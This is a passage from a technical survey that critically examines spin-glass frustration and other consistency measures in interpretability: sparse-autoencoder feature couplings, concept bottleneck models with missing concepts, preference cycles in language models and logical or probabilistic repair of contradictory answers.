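It makes sense that the cosine failed, because two features can cover neighbouring parts of a manifold without pointing in similar directions. But the test involved only nine features, and conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model and is much easier to calculate. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer fitted couplings over simple counts of which features are active together.

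The method also worked without known groups. Applied to an autoencoder with 32,768 features, it recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that the researchers had not been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is useful because nobody had to think of the concept in advance, but the discovery relied on finding strongly related features, not on frustration.

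Bhalla and colleagues describe recovery after training as "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups. Goodfire also says in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* that it does not consider this approach the most efficient. In a later post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe an alternative that learns groups of directions during training, so it needs no Ising model afterwards. It recovered the shapes of artificial manifolds like those above much better than a standard sparse autoencoder did.

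*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups features using the mutual information between the on/off states of each pair, rather than an Ising model. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 clusters. Mutual information is never negative, so these links have no signs and cannot form a frustrated loop.

### Mutual exclusion as a false alarm

Bhalla and colleagues tell the three regimes apart by averaging the sign of the coupling over all pairs in a group. An average near +1 indicates capture, and one near −1 indicates shattering. They do not count frustrated loops, and they call both states ordered, although every triangle is frustrated in a group with only negative couplings.

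A count of frustrated triangles would mislead for features that exclude one another, as it would for the labels "cat", "dog" and "horse". Suppose that features for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday are each active on about a tenth of the inputs, and that two are almost never active together. An Ising model with all three couplings at −1 and all three fields at −3 describes this well:

| Active features | Energy | Share of inputs |
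|---|---|---|
| none | −6 | 71% |
| one | −4 | 29% |
| two | +2 | 0.07% |
| three | +12 | almost 0 |

The triangle is frustrated, although the three concepts are consistent. The fields give the model a single ground state, in which all three features are off, instead of the six that the couplings alone would produce. That state violates all three couplings, but the fields lower its energy by more than the couplings raise it.

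The conflict disappears if we write the same model with xᵢ = 1 for "on" and 0 for "off":

E = 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 4(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) − 6

Every term now has its lowest value when all three features are off, so the system is unfrustrated under Cugliandolo's general definition, although the probabilities are unchanged. The couplings are still negative, but in this notation two inactive features no longer violate a negative coupling.

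Seven mutually exclusive features, one for each day of the week, would form 35 triangles, all of them frustrated. If two of the days never occurred together in the data, the best-fitting coupling between them would be infinitely negative without the penalty used in fitting. The strongest apparent conflicts could therefore come from ordinary mutual exclusion.

Dilution can produce the same false alarm. A manifold might have three regions, each covered by three features, with positive couplings within regions and negative couplings between them. Of the 84 triangles, only the 27 with one feature from each region are frustrated. With two regions, no triangle would be frustrated, although the group would still have couplings of both signs. The share of frustrated triangles in this example therefore depends on the number of regions. Davis's version of balance theory, which allows more than two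 camps, would count both arrangements as balanced.

### Attention as a spin system

Other researchers have applied spin models to a network's internals without fitting them to on/off data. *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (Bhattacharjee and Lee, 2025) tests a proposal by Huo and Johnson that treats each token's vector as a spin. The couplings between spins come from the weights that produce queries and keys, and unlike the couplings in an Ising model, they can differ between the two directions.

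The test used GPT-2 small, an older language model with 144 attention heads (separate attention operations) across 12 layers. Bhattacharjee and Lee wrote 20 factual prompts and chose a correct and an incorrect next token for each. For every head, they calculated how much its output should favour the correct token and compared this with how much the whole model favoured it.

The best match was head 5 in layer 3, with a correlation of about −0.70 across the 20 prompts. The negative sign means that the head tended to oppose the model's final preference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bhattacharjee and Lee picked the strongest of 144 correlations. If the heads were independent and none were related to the answers, the strongest correlation would still be this large about one time in ten. The calculation also used the tokens' original vectors, whereas a head in layer 3 receives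 vectors that earlier layers have changed.

Bhattacharjee and Lee then switched off individual heads for a prompt about what cows eat. The full model gave "herbivores" a score 0.85 lower than "omnivores". The gap was 0.88 without the head that the theory had picked out, but grew to 1.72 without a control head from the first layer, which had a low correlation overall. On this prompt, the control head had a much larger effect than the head the theory had picked out, although they say that their experiments confirm a causal link.

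The spin model contributed a way to calculate scores, but most of that calculation is the ordinary arithmetic of an attention head, including the value and output weights, which are not part of the pairwise energy. Bhattacharjee and Lee did not look for frustrated loops, and a correlation between scores would not reveal any.

### Overlaps between latent vectors

In *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) used different tools from spin-glass theory to study *variational autoencoders*. These networks compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and reconstruct the image from it. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a chosen distribution, so that decoding a random vector from that distribution should produce a new image.

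They treat the numbers in a latent vector as continuous spins and calculate the overlap between the vectors of two different images. They call the representation disordered if most overlaps are near zero and ordered if most are clearly positive. They use the variance of the overlaps as a *susceptibility*, which in physics measures how strongly a system responds to a small change and often peaks near a phase transition.

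An extra term in the loss acts like a magnetic field, pushing the latent vectors into a smaller region of the space. Ascárate and colleagues argue that networks work best when this term has an intermediate strength, where the susceptibility is highest. They support this with results on detecting unusual images, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The term raised the score from about 0.66 to 0.76 for pictures from a Mars rover, and from about 0.74 to 0.79 for pictures of galaxies.

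These overlaps differ from those of a spin glass, where physicists compare replicas with identical couplings. Here, the energy of a latent vector includes the error in reconstructing a particular image, so each image has its own energy function. An overlap between two latent vectors therefore measures how similarly the network encodes two images, and a wide range of overlaps does not imply that a single energy landscape has many valleys.

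Ascárate and colleagues interpret a broad spread of distances among unusual galaxies as replica symmetry breaking, the many-state structure that Parisi found in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. But those galaxies range from almost normal to very strange, which would also produce a broad spread.

A "disordered" representation has not necessarily lost information. On MNIST, a simple classifier based on the nearest latent vectors identified more than 90% of the digits in both the ordered and the disordered networks. The two looked different only after the researchers reduced each vector from 128 numbers to three by averaging neighbouring numbers. These averages are arbitrary because the order of the numbers in a standard variational autoencoder is arbitrary.

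## Can a frustrated triple of concepts reveal a missing concept?

If the list of concepts in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is *incomplete*, meaning that the task also depends on something else, the model will make avoidable mistakes or pass the missing information along in another way. Its builders would like to know that a concept is missing and, ideally, which one.

In March 2026, researchers proposed using frustration to find missing concepts. They define *concept frustration* as a contradiction that arises when an unlisted concept makes listed concepts relate in ways that do not fit people's existing understanding of them. To detect it, they train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations as the concept bottleneck model (CBM) and look for dictionary directions that form frustrated triangles with pairs of the CBM's concepts. This is the most direct application of frustration to interpretability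 so far, but the evidence that it can find missing concepts is weak.

### Distances on a globe

The team's example is a treasure hunter who describes each location by two concepts, its distances to the North Pole and the South Pole, both measured parallel to the surface. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving further from the other, so the hunter expects the two distances to be opposed.

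But the treasure may be underground. At depth d in a globe of radius 1, a location lies on a smaller sphere of radius 1 − d, and its distances to the two poles of that sphere add up to

C₁ + C₂ = π(1 − d)

Digging straight down therefore shortens both distances. A hunter with no concept of depth would expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but would see both shrink. The expected relation between the distances is negative, and depth is negatively related to each of them, so the triangle is frustrated. On a flat, disc-shaped world, digging changes neither distance, so there is no conflict.

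The team argues that earlier work mostly valued machine-learned concepts that are independent of human ones. A concept like depth is instead useful because it changes how the known concepts relate to each other. The team compares this to a scientific discovery that forces people to reinterpret what they already knew.

However, one relation in the frustrated triangle was expected rather than measured. In the team's simulated globe, where all directions from the centre and all depths are equally likely, the correlation between the two distances is +0.14, and the correlation between depth and each distance is −0.75. With one positive and two negative correlations, the measured triangle is balanced. The two distances are perfectly opposed only among locations at the same depth, so the contradiction comes from comparing an expectation formed at one depth with data from all depths.

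### The Fisher-weighted score

The team's score uses similarities between directions in activation space instead of correlations. An ordinary cosine gives equal weight to every dimension, including those that have nothing to do with the task. To focus on the relevant ones, the team trains a black-box classifier with one hidden layer to predict the same outcome from the same activations a. Let p be the probability it assigns to the outcome, and let g be the gradient of its log-odds, the direction in which its answer changes fastest. The *Fisher information matrix* measures how much a small change in the activations affects the prediction. For this classifier it is

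F(a) = p(1 − p) g gᵀ

The team averages this matrix over activations where the classifier is unsure (p between 0.2 and 0.8) to get F̄. The similarity between two directions u and v has the sign of uᵀF̄v, which is positive if moving along u tends to change the classifier's answer the same way as moving along v.

Let Z_rl be the similarity between two known concepts r and l, and let S_rj and S_lj be their similarities to dictionary direction j. The triple is frustrated if

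sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj S_lj)

This condition is Toulouse's loop test, because it holds when the product of the three similarities is negative. The pairwise score for r and l uses the dictionary direction that frustrates them most. A global score, γ, summarises the pairwise scores across all known concepts.

At any single point, no triple can be frustrated. The matrix there has rank one, so the similarity between u and v is p(1 − p)(g·u)(g·v). Multiplying the three similarities gives

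[p(1 − p)]³ (g·r)² (g·l)² (g·j)²

which is never negative. This is the Mattis model again, with g·u in place of the random sign ξ. Frustration can appear only when the average includes points with different gradients. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so with one as the black box the score would be zero whatever the concepts were.

Whether a triple is frustrated also depends on the choice of points. Take three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with the first horizontal. Suppose the gradient is horizontal at some points and vertical at others, with shares w and 1 − w of the total weight. The first direction then has similarity −w/2 with each of the other two, which have similarity w − 3/4 with each other. The same three directions are therefore frustrated if w is below 3/4 and balanced if it is above.

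The team acknowledges that a more complex black-box model might give a richer geometry. They also tried five ranges for p. The round world scored higher than the flat one with all five, so the result doesn't depend on one range. But the team used 0.2 to 0.8 for every experiment because it gave the strongest difference, so the p-value they report for the globe is the best of five.

### What a hidden concept does to accuracy

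The team also proved a theorem about how hidden concepts affect the best possible classifier that uses only the known ones. It assumes that all concepts follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Each has a weight in the task, and the correct label depends on whether the weighted sum of all the concepts, plus noise with variance σ², is positive. The accuracy is then

½ + (1/π) arctan √[(T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + σ²)]

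In the definitions below, ψₖ and ψᵤ are the task weights of the known and unknown concepts, and the B's are blocks of their covariance matrix:

| Term | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | ψₖᵀ Bₖₖ ψₖ | signal from the known concepts |
| T₂ | ψₖᵀ Bₖᵤ ψᵤ | how far the hidden signal reinforces or cancels the known one |
| T₃ | ψᵤᵀ Bᵤₖ Bₖₖ⁻¹ Bₖᵤ ψᵤ | hidden signal that the known concepts predict |
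| T₄ | ψᵤᵀ B_temp ψᵤ | hidden signal that they cannot predict |

B_temp is the covariance of the hidden concepts given the known concepts. The proof writes the weighted sum as the best guess from the known concepts, with variance T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃, plus an independent error with variance T₄ + σ². The classifier is right when the guess and the full sum have the same sign. Since both are Gaussian, the arctangent gives the probability of this.

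For example, take two known concepts, each with variance 1, and a covariance of −0.5 between them. There is one hidden concept, all three task weights are 1, and T₄ + σ² is also 1. The accuracy depends on the hidden concept's covariances with the known ones:

| Covariances with known concepts 1 and 2 | Triangle | T₁ | 2T₂ | T₃ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 and −0.25 | frustrated | 1 | −1 | 0.25 | 65% |
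| 0 and 0 | no relation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| +0.25 and −0.25 | balanced | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 76% |
| +0.25 and +0.25 | frustrated | 1 | +1 | 0.25 | 81% |

The two frustrated cases have the lowest and highest accuracy, so the sign pattern among the three concepts does not determine whether a hidden concept does harm.

The difference comes from the task weights. Each term in the sum T₂ is the product of a known concept's weight, its covariance with a hidden concept, and the hidden concept's weight. We can think of each term as a loop from the task to a known concept, then to the hidden concept and back to the task. Both loops are frustrated and accuracy falls when the covariances are −0.25, while both are balanced and accuracy rises when they are +0.25. The conflict that reduces accuracy therefore involves the task as well as the concepts.

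The theorem's main limitation, as the team says, is that it assumes a linear-Gaussian model. In defense of this assumption, they say that CBMs usually combine concepts linearly, and that researchers often assume concepts can be read approximately linearly from the activations of large pretrained models.

### Simulated data

For the globe, the team ran 50 simulations of each geometry, each with 8,000 locations. A random linear map turned the two distances and the depth into 64 noisy activations. The task was to decide whether a location was within 0.75 of a particular point on the equator. The CBM learned the two distances but not the depth. The dictionary had 60 directions.

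The Fisher-weighted score averaged 0.126 in the flat world and 0.198 in the round one (p = 0.0059). The version based on ordinary similarities showed no significant difference (p = 0.118). The higher Fisher-weighted score did not come with lower CBM accuracy, which was 81.1% in the flat world and 82.4% in the round one. The black-box classifier also improved, from 87.6% to 89.4%, so its lead over the CBM grew by only about half a percentage point.

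The second experiment used 600 synthetic datasets, each with 50 concepts. The CBM included between 10 and 40 of these, and the others were hidden. In a third of the datasets, the hidden concepts were independent of the included ones. In the rest, each hidden concept was correlated with one pair of included concepts, in a way that was either consistent with the relation between the two or opposed to it.

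| Average | Independent | Consistent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box accuracy | 93.5% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| CBM accuracy | 78.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Squared error of predicted concepts | 2.1 | 40.9 | 63.7 |
| Fisher-weighted score | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| Ordinary score | 0.0076 | 0.0074 | 0.0080 |

CBM accuracy was lower and the Fisher-weighted score was higher with frustrating hidden concepts than with consistent ones (p < 0.0001 for both). But most of the accuracy loss and more than half of the rise in the score also occurred with consistent hidden concepts. Any correlation between hidden and known concepts raises the score, and frustration raises it further.

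The theorem does not explain the loss of accuracy. T₁ and T₄ were the same in all three settings, and T₂ was small and did not differ significantly between them. T₃ was zero for independent hidden concepts, positive for correlated ones, and typically larger in the frustrating setting than in the consistent one. According to the formula, the best possible classifier should typically do better when the hidden concepts are correlated, and best when they are frustrating, but the trained CBMs did worse with correlated hidden concepts and worst with frustrating ones.

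The errors in the predicted concepts suggest another possible cause: the CBMs had trouble reading the known concepts from the activations. To keep the covariance matrix valid, the team's method gives correlated hidden concepts extra variance, sometimes an enormous amount. In the consistent setting, T₃ averaged 2.8 million, compared with 251 for T₁. Variation this large in the hidden concepts could make the known concepts hard to learn in a fixed amount of training.

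### Sarcasm, gulls and terns

The team then tested two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using activations from the language model DeBERTa. The three concepts were positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity, all taken from a separate sentiment classifier. Positive and negative sentiment are inversely correlated, and intensity correlates positively with both, so the signs are minus, plus and plus.

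The second task was telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs from CUB, a dataset of bird images with labelled attributes. White upperparts are positively correlated with both a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern, but those two are negatively correlated with each other, so this triangle is frustrated too.

For each task, the team trained one CBM on the first two concepts and another on all three. They compared both with the same dictionary of 300 directions and calculated the score for the first two concepts only. They repeated this in ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and leaves out a different part each time.

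| Average over ten folds | Sarcasm, two concepts | Sarcasm, three concepts | Birds, two concepts | Birds, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted score | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.006 |
| CBM accuracy | 72.8% | 80.5% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the third concept lowered the score in both tasks (p = 0.0488 for each). The ordinary score did not change significantly. Accuracy rose, but not significantly (p = 0.058 and 0.097).

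The identical p-values are less of a coincidence than they look. The team used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the hypothesis. With ten differences, the test can give only certain p-values. The largest one below 0.05 is 0.0488, and the next one up is 0.064. In each task, between one and three folds went against the hypothesis.

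Even these p-values are probably too low, because the test assumes that the ten differences are independent, but any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their data. For sarcasm, a few folds also account for most of the drop in the average score. The average fell by 0.039, but the team's estimate of the median difference is only 0.003.

The team also chose the triples because they were frustrated. The experiments therefore show that the score falls when someone adds a concept already known to be frustrating, but not that a high score leads to a concept nobody had thought of.

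It is also unclear what these triples contradict. The team measured all three similarities on actual directions, so the triples can only contradict what people expect. The team states that expectation for the globe example. In the sarcasm example, few people would expect positive and negative sentiment to go together just because both can be intense. That triple looks more like "cat", "dog" and "horse", which are frustrated because they are mutually exclusive.

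### Leakage as an alternative explanation

The score could have fallen for reasons other than frustration. In these CBMs, each predicted concept is a weighted sum of the activations, and the loss has a separate term for the accuracy of each concept. Those terms alone would give "positive sentiment" the same direction whether or not "intensity" is on the list. Both CBMs use the same dictionary, and the black-box classifier does not use the list. So apart from random variation in training, only the task loss can make the score differ between the two CBMs, by shifting the concepts' directions towards anything that helps to predict sarcasm.

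Researchers call this *leakage*. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it as extra information, about the task or about other concepts, that a model stores in its learned concepts. For example, a model might recommend cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. During training, the model could learn to store information about the spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also overwrite the information about the spread, which would change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

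Leakage does not require a frustrated triple. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained CBMs on each at three levels of concept supervision. Leakage increased in 14 of the 15 cases. If a missing concept causes leakage whatever its signs, adding it back could correct the other concepts' directions and lower the frustration score. The sarcasm and bird experiments did not control for this. A control experiment would add a useful third concept that forms a balanced triangle with the first two. If the score fell just as much, frustration would not explain the drop.

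### A null model for the largest conflict

The pairwise score uses the most frustrating of many dictionary directions, so it can be high by chance. If two concepts are nearly at right angles, about 150 of 300 random directions would frustrate them, and the strongest of those would stand out even if it were meaningless. The team argues that the maximum captures the strongest contradiction, but accepts that other ways of choosing a direction might add information.

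Comparing two CBMs with the same dictionary removes part of this problem, but someone with only one CBM needs a null model. A similar study, *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), shows how misleading a score can be without one. It tested how well sums of a few dictionary directions could reproduce the directions of a CBM's concepts. On the bird photographs, using one standard image network, a trained dictionary covered 25% of the concepts' total strength and a random one covered 65%. The trained dictionary was better by other measures, such as how accurately its activations predicted the CBM's.

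Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed some parts of a sparse autoencoder, such as its dictionary directions, at random values and trained the rest as usual. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and came equally close in tests of finding and editing particular concepts. Calculating the frustration score with fixed random directions would show how much the score depends on what the dictionary has learned. One could also randomise the network under study. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoders often get similar scores on trained and untrained language models, and they recommend randomised baselines as a routine check.

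The maximum also depends on which dictionary the researcher trains. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and only 30% of the features were shared. The most frustrating direction in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another. Keeping only directions that recur across dictionaries would help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many features recur across autoencoder training runs when the language model is trained, but few do when its weights are random.

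A low score would not prove that the list is complete, because the missing concept may not be in the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four reproduced the data fairly well but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

### Simpler tests for missing concepts

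In the synthetic datasets, the performance gap between the black-box classifier and the CBM is a simpler warning sign. When the hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, the frustration score was at its lowest, but the black-box classifier still beat the CBM by 15 percentage points. This gap shows that the CBM is failing to use something in the activations, whether or not any triple is frustrated.

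Such a gap could also mean that the CBM predicts its listed concepts badly. To rule this out, Parisini and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the correct values of the concepts, starting with a linear one and then trying more flexible ones. If none does well, the list is probably incomplete. When they removed concepts, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 83.6% on the bird dataset and from 99.9% to 84.0% on a dataset of skin lesions.

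A linear classifier alone is not enough to tell whether a concept is missing. In three datasets where the concept list was complete but the outcome was a nonlinear function of it, the classifier's accuracy was between 69% and 86%, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a missing concept. If the labels are noisy, even a flexible classifier with a complete list will fall short of perfect accuracy, so the black-box accuracy is still a useful reference.

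A missing concept also does no harm if the others predict it. *ReCBM* (2026) uses this to shorten concept lists, searching for small sets from which a model can reconstruct the remaining concepts and still predict the outcome. In the theorem's terms, a missing concept that the others predict adds to T₃ but not to T₄.

These tests show that something is missing but not what it is. The frustration score at least gives a candidate, the dictionary direction that produces the maximum, along with the two concepts it conflicts with. However, the team reports only the size of the score for sarcasm and birds, not whether the direction that produced it represented sentiment intensity or a solid wing pattern.

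Looking at a model's mistakes can also identify a missing concept. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes a model that classifies images from an internal representation and can also express that representation as named concepts. On rotated handwritten digits, the concepts alone kept 92% of the representation's above-chance information. Of 25,000 test images, the model classified 2,120 correctly from the full representation but not from the concepts. The most common error was reading a 4 as a 7, in 108 images. Many of these 4s had open tops, and none of the named concepts described an open top, although one of the numbers in the internal representation separated open tops from closed ones.

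A fair comparison of these methods needs a task in which the missing concept is known. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) provides one, using pictures of two fictional types of robot that differ partly in whether their feet are pointed or flat. The concept list for one set of CBMs contained six specific foot shapes instead of "pointed or flat", and 40% of the test robots had a foot shape that was not on the list. Even with every listed concept corrected, the standard CBM classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointed or flat" on the list, the figures were 91% and 93%.

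Three more elaborate architectures let information from the picture bypass the listed concepts, but none of them beat the black-box model's 88% either. In one, a simple classifier could recover the missing foot shape from the internal vectors with 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds 20 unlabelled numbers to carry whatever the list leaves out, and tests this after cutting the bird dataset's list from 112 concepts to 22. Parisini and colleagues warn that a model may come to rely on such a channel instead of its named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that human corrections to the concepts did not improve some models until the list was complete.

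The robot benchmark would be a good test of the frustration score because the missing concept is known. One could check whether the most frustrating dictionary direction separates pointed feet from flat ones, and whether it does so more reliably than a list of the robots the model gets wrong.

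## What do other tests of consistency detect?

The concept-frustration score depends on an expectation about how concepts relate, which its users often leave unstated. Several other tests start from an explicit requirement, such as a rule of logic. They look for the same general fault, relations that cannot all hold together, but they use different evidence:

| Test | What must hold | What researchers measure | Source of the data |
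|---|---|---|---|
| Preference cycles | one set of scores explains all choices | choices between two items | outputs |
| Logical repair | answers obey stated rules | yes-or-no answers | outputs |
| Probability checks | answers obey the axioms of probability | stated probabilities | outputs |
| Sheaf energy | neighbouring vectors agree after translation | vectors at the nodes of a graph | outputs or activations |
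| Contextuality | one joint distribution gives all the statistics | answers to overlapping sets of questions | outputs |

### Preference cycles

Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by one unit. If each item has a score s that explains these choices, then s_A − s_B = 1, s_B − s_C = 1 and s_C − s_A = 1. The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so no set of scores can explain the choices.

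Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, call this loop sum the *curl*. Their method, the *Hodge decomposition*, splits any table of pairwise comparisons into three parts whose squared sizes add up to the total:

- The gradient part consists of the differences between the best-fitting scores.
- The curl part is the inconsistency around triangles.
- The harmonic part is inconsistency that appears only around longer loops.

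In the example, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the whole table is curl. If A instead beat C by one unit, the loop sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3 would account for eight ninths of the sum of squared margins. If A beat C by two units, the loop sum would be 0 and the scores would fit exactly. A harmonic part can arise only when some comparisons are missing. For example, four items arranged in a square might each beat the next, with no comparisons across the diagonals.

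A preference cycle differs from a frustrated loop because its signs depend on the direction of travel. "A over B by 1" means the same as "B over A by −1", so going around a triangle the other way reverses all three signs, which changes the sign of their product. Toulouse's sign test therefore gives no definite answer, but testing whether the preferences around the loop sum to zero gives the same answer in both directions. Finding the scores that best fit the preferences is an ordinary least-squares calculation, whereas finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is NP-hard, like finding a ground state.

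A cycle shows that no single scale explains the choices, but it need not be a mistake. Jiang and colleagues point out that even one person can produce a cycle by using several criteria. For example, someone comparing flats by price, size and location might prefer whichever flat wins on two of the three. Under that rule, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

### Cycles in language models

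When choices are random, a quarter of all triples are cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for three items are cycles. This fraction is a baseline for measurements on language models.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two questions and then answer the one they chose. More capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67). Part of this trend comes from position bias, a tendency to choose whichever option is in a particular place. A model that always picks the first option has no preference between the questions, but if their order is random, its choices are random too and can form cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation was no longer significant. On a second set of tasks, taken from various occupations, the same exclusion left a correlation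 of only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because the choices are incoherent whether or not position bias is the cause. For someone looking for a conflict between concepts, however, cycles caused by position bias are false positives.

The size of a violation also matters. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) notes that if a judge prefers A to B and B to C, a simple count of violations treats a 49% chance of choosing A over C the same as a 0% chance. The paper therefore adds a graded measure.

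*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, controlling for position, wording and labels. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

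To rule out chance, Chawla and colleagues tested a condition that choices must meet if they come from one set of scores plus independent noise. If A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The models violated this condition significantly on every task, even with the wording and order held fixed. The test detects more than cycles, because the condition would also fail if A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 90% of the time and A beat C only 70% of the time, which is not a cycle.

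Their explanation is that each model switches between several orderings, each consistent on its own. Combining such orderings can produce a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. If a third of the answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A and a third follow C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A mixture of orderings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ordering did.

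A mixture of orderings cannot explain every violation. In any single ordering, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are true, so in a mixture their three rates can add up to at most 2. A cycle with a rate of 90% for each pair would need a total of 2.7, so no mixture can produce it. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best fit used essentially one ordering, which leaves the violations there unexplained. DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective count of 4.89 orderings on the moral dilemmas, but the fit allowed at most five and became less reliable at five in tests on artificial data.

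A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one, though Denver actually ranks 19th. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, since no difference in values could explain it.

A model can also be inconsistent in the same way every time. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. On all four datasets, the Llama model had the fewest cycles within a run and the Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs. But the Qwen model also had the most cycles on three of the four. Getting the same ranking from repeated runs is therefore no evidence that the underlying choices are consistent with one another.

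Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about constant as they added items, whereas it falls quickly in a standard model with evenly spaced scores. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the share would stay constant whatever caused the cycles.

### Repairing contradictory answers

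Logical tests detect when a model's answers break rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers along with 2,612 rules about animals and plants. Each rule had a weight, and each answer counted as a further rule, weighted by the model's confidence. A *MaxSAT* solver then looked for the true-or-false values that minimized the total weight of broken rules.

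For example, the model answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which violates one of the rules. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would conflict with the model's answer that a pine is a tree.

Finding an Ising ground state is a special case of weighted MaxSAT. A negative coupling between two spins becomes two rules, "at least one is +1" and "at least one is −1", each with weight |J|. Equal spins break exactly one of them. The minimum total weight of broken rules is then the frustration index multiplied by the total coupling strength. MaxSAT can also use one of the two rules without the other. For example, "not both a cat and a dog" is satisfied when neither is present, which avoids the false alarm that an Ising model gives for mutually exclusive categories.

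Kassner and colleagues tested the method on Macaw, a question-answering model, with about 12,500 facts. They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied. The solver raised consistency from 72.5% to 96.0% and accuracy, measured by the F1 score, from 69 to 86.

Greater consistency does not guarantee better answers. Macaw's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but the solver reversed it because many weak rules, such as those about tails and catching mice, together outweighed it. The rules really were violated, but the error was in the rules and their weights.

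*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the handwritten rules with a second model that estimated whether one answer implied or contradicted another. A MaxSAT solver then chose among the answers. This method, ConCoRD, raised the F1 score of Macaw's large version from 0.831 to 0.914. With the handwritten rules instead, the answers were slightly more consistent (0.934 against 0.920) but less accurate (an F1 score of 0.862).

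Checking claims in pairs can also miss a contradiction. "Ann or Bob has the key", "Ann does not have it" and "Bob does not have it" are compatible two at a time but not all together. To catch such cases, *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a language model to find small conflicting sets of claims, then keeps as many of the other claims as possible. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a logic solver to compare each new answer with earlier ones. If they conflict, the method first tries to change or weaken the new answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails.

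### Incoherent probabilities

Probabilities allow a stricter test, because their axioms have no exceptions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the *law of total probability*:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a news source being careful. It also assigns the source's claim an 80% probability of being true if the source is careful and 20% if it is careless. These probabilities imply that the claim is 50% likely to be true. If the model gives 60% when asked directly, its answers are incoherent, with a gap of 0.41 in log-odds.

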